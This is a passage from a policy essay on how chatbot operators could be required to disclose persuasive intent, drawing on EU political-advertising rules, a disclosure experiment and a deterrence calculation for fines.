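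The campaign has to do much more. It needs consent from the parent and the self-employed man to use their data, and it cannot buy that data from a broker. If it treats the parent's anxiety as a medical condition, it cannot use that information at all. If it pays a platform to deliver the messages, each recipient must see a label and be able to find out why they were chosen. Once the archive is running, the self-employed man could discover that other voters had read about school nurses. His message would still omit the fact about the charge on small businesses, because the regulation does not cover the content of advertisements.

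These differences partly reflect a sensible judgement that votes need more protection than purchases. The influence is equally hidden from the recipient in all three cases, so its visibility does not explain the differences.

### The case for compulsory intent disclosure

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose extending the logic of the political advertising rules to persuasive AI in general. A chatbot's operator would have to disclose its aim and instructions as well as its identity. The main evidence for the proposal is their experiment, in which this disclosure halved the chatbot's effect while an AI label had no measurable effect. They also argue that hidden influence is objectionable because its purpose is concealed, and that a label about the speaker does not reveal that purpose.

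The proposal is practical in that an operator who has instructed a chatbot to argue for a policy already has those instructions in writing and can show them to users with little effort. Regulators could also compare the published instructions with those the chatbot was given, which is easier than deciding whether a given sentence is manipulative.

However, a model's instructions do not always include the purpose of its messages. Meta trained AdLlama to write text that gets clicks, and a prompt requesting a good advertisement would not reveal that aim. If the law covered only written instructions, operators could avoid disclosing their aims by training models to pursue them. A disclosure rule should therefore also require senders to state what result they measure and reward. For the flu message, the parent would learn more from "we count bookings" than from "we want you to get vaccinated",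 which she can already see.

The parent's case also shows a limit of the proposal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research showing that disclosure adds little where the aim is already obvious, as it is in a vaccine reminder and in most advertising. The parent has not been told that the message was tailored to her.

### Dishonest senders and tired readers

Any such rule relies on senders to describe themselves truthfully. The political advertising regulation already does, and the Commission describes it as "a system of truthful self-declaration", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU guidelines on political-ads regulation*. Honest senders lose influence and some of their reputation by disclosing, and senders that lie avoid these losses unless someone catches them.

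A simple calculation shows what it would take to remove that advantage. Let $G$ be the value to the sender of the full, undisclosed effect, $S$ the share that survives disclosure, $p$ the chance of getting caught and $F$ the fine. For a sender that cares only about money, honesty pays if

$$pF > (1-S)G$$

If undisclosed persuasion is worth €1 million, disclosure would halve that value, and regulators catch 2 percent of offenders, the fine has to exceed €25 million to deter violations. If regular inspections raise the chance of getting caught to 50 percent, a fine of just over €1 million is enough. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accordingly want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Without inspections, a disclosure rule could make matters worse, because people who expect a notice may take its absence as a sign that nobody is trying to persuade them.

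The effect of disclosure may also fade with repetition, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge. Participants in the experiment had only one conversation with a disclosure, and someone who saw fifty notices a day would probably stop reading them. Some fading would be harmless, since a person who has read many notices may already know that a party's chatbot argues for the party. But people who skip notices out of habit will also miss the one that discloses something unexpected, such as the use of questions they typed while worried about a child.

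Participants at the EDPB's meeting suggested layered notices, with a short, plain statement first and the details in a further layer. They also wanted senders to avoid vague words such as "may" and to distinguish what the sponsor decided from what the platform decided. One speaker cited internal research suggesting that transparency does little to change people's views and does not undo the effects of microtargeting. This is consistent with the small effect of warnings in Carrella's experiments.

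The harm that disclosure does to legitimate campaigns is harder to avoid. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments may want to use chatbots to inform people and build support, and that disclosure led people to judge the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly. Disclosure might hurt a health agency less if its instructions to the chatbot didn't include hiding the agency's aim, but no one has yet measured how much less.

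The case for requiring operators to disclose persuasive intent is strongest for chatbots that seem neutral but have instructions to promote a product or a position. Users cannot see the aim, the operator can state it in a sentence, and regulators can check it. If the duty covered every persuasive message, many notices would repeat what people already know. For one-way tailored messages, recipients would learn more from a short notice that personal data shaped the text, with a link to the standard version.
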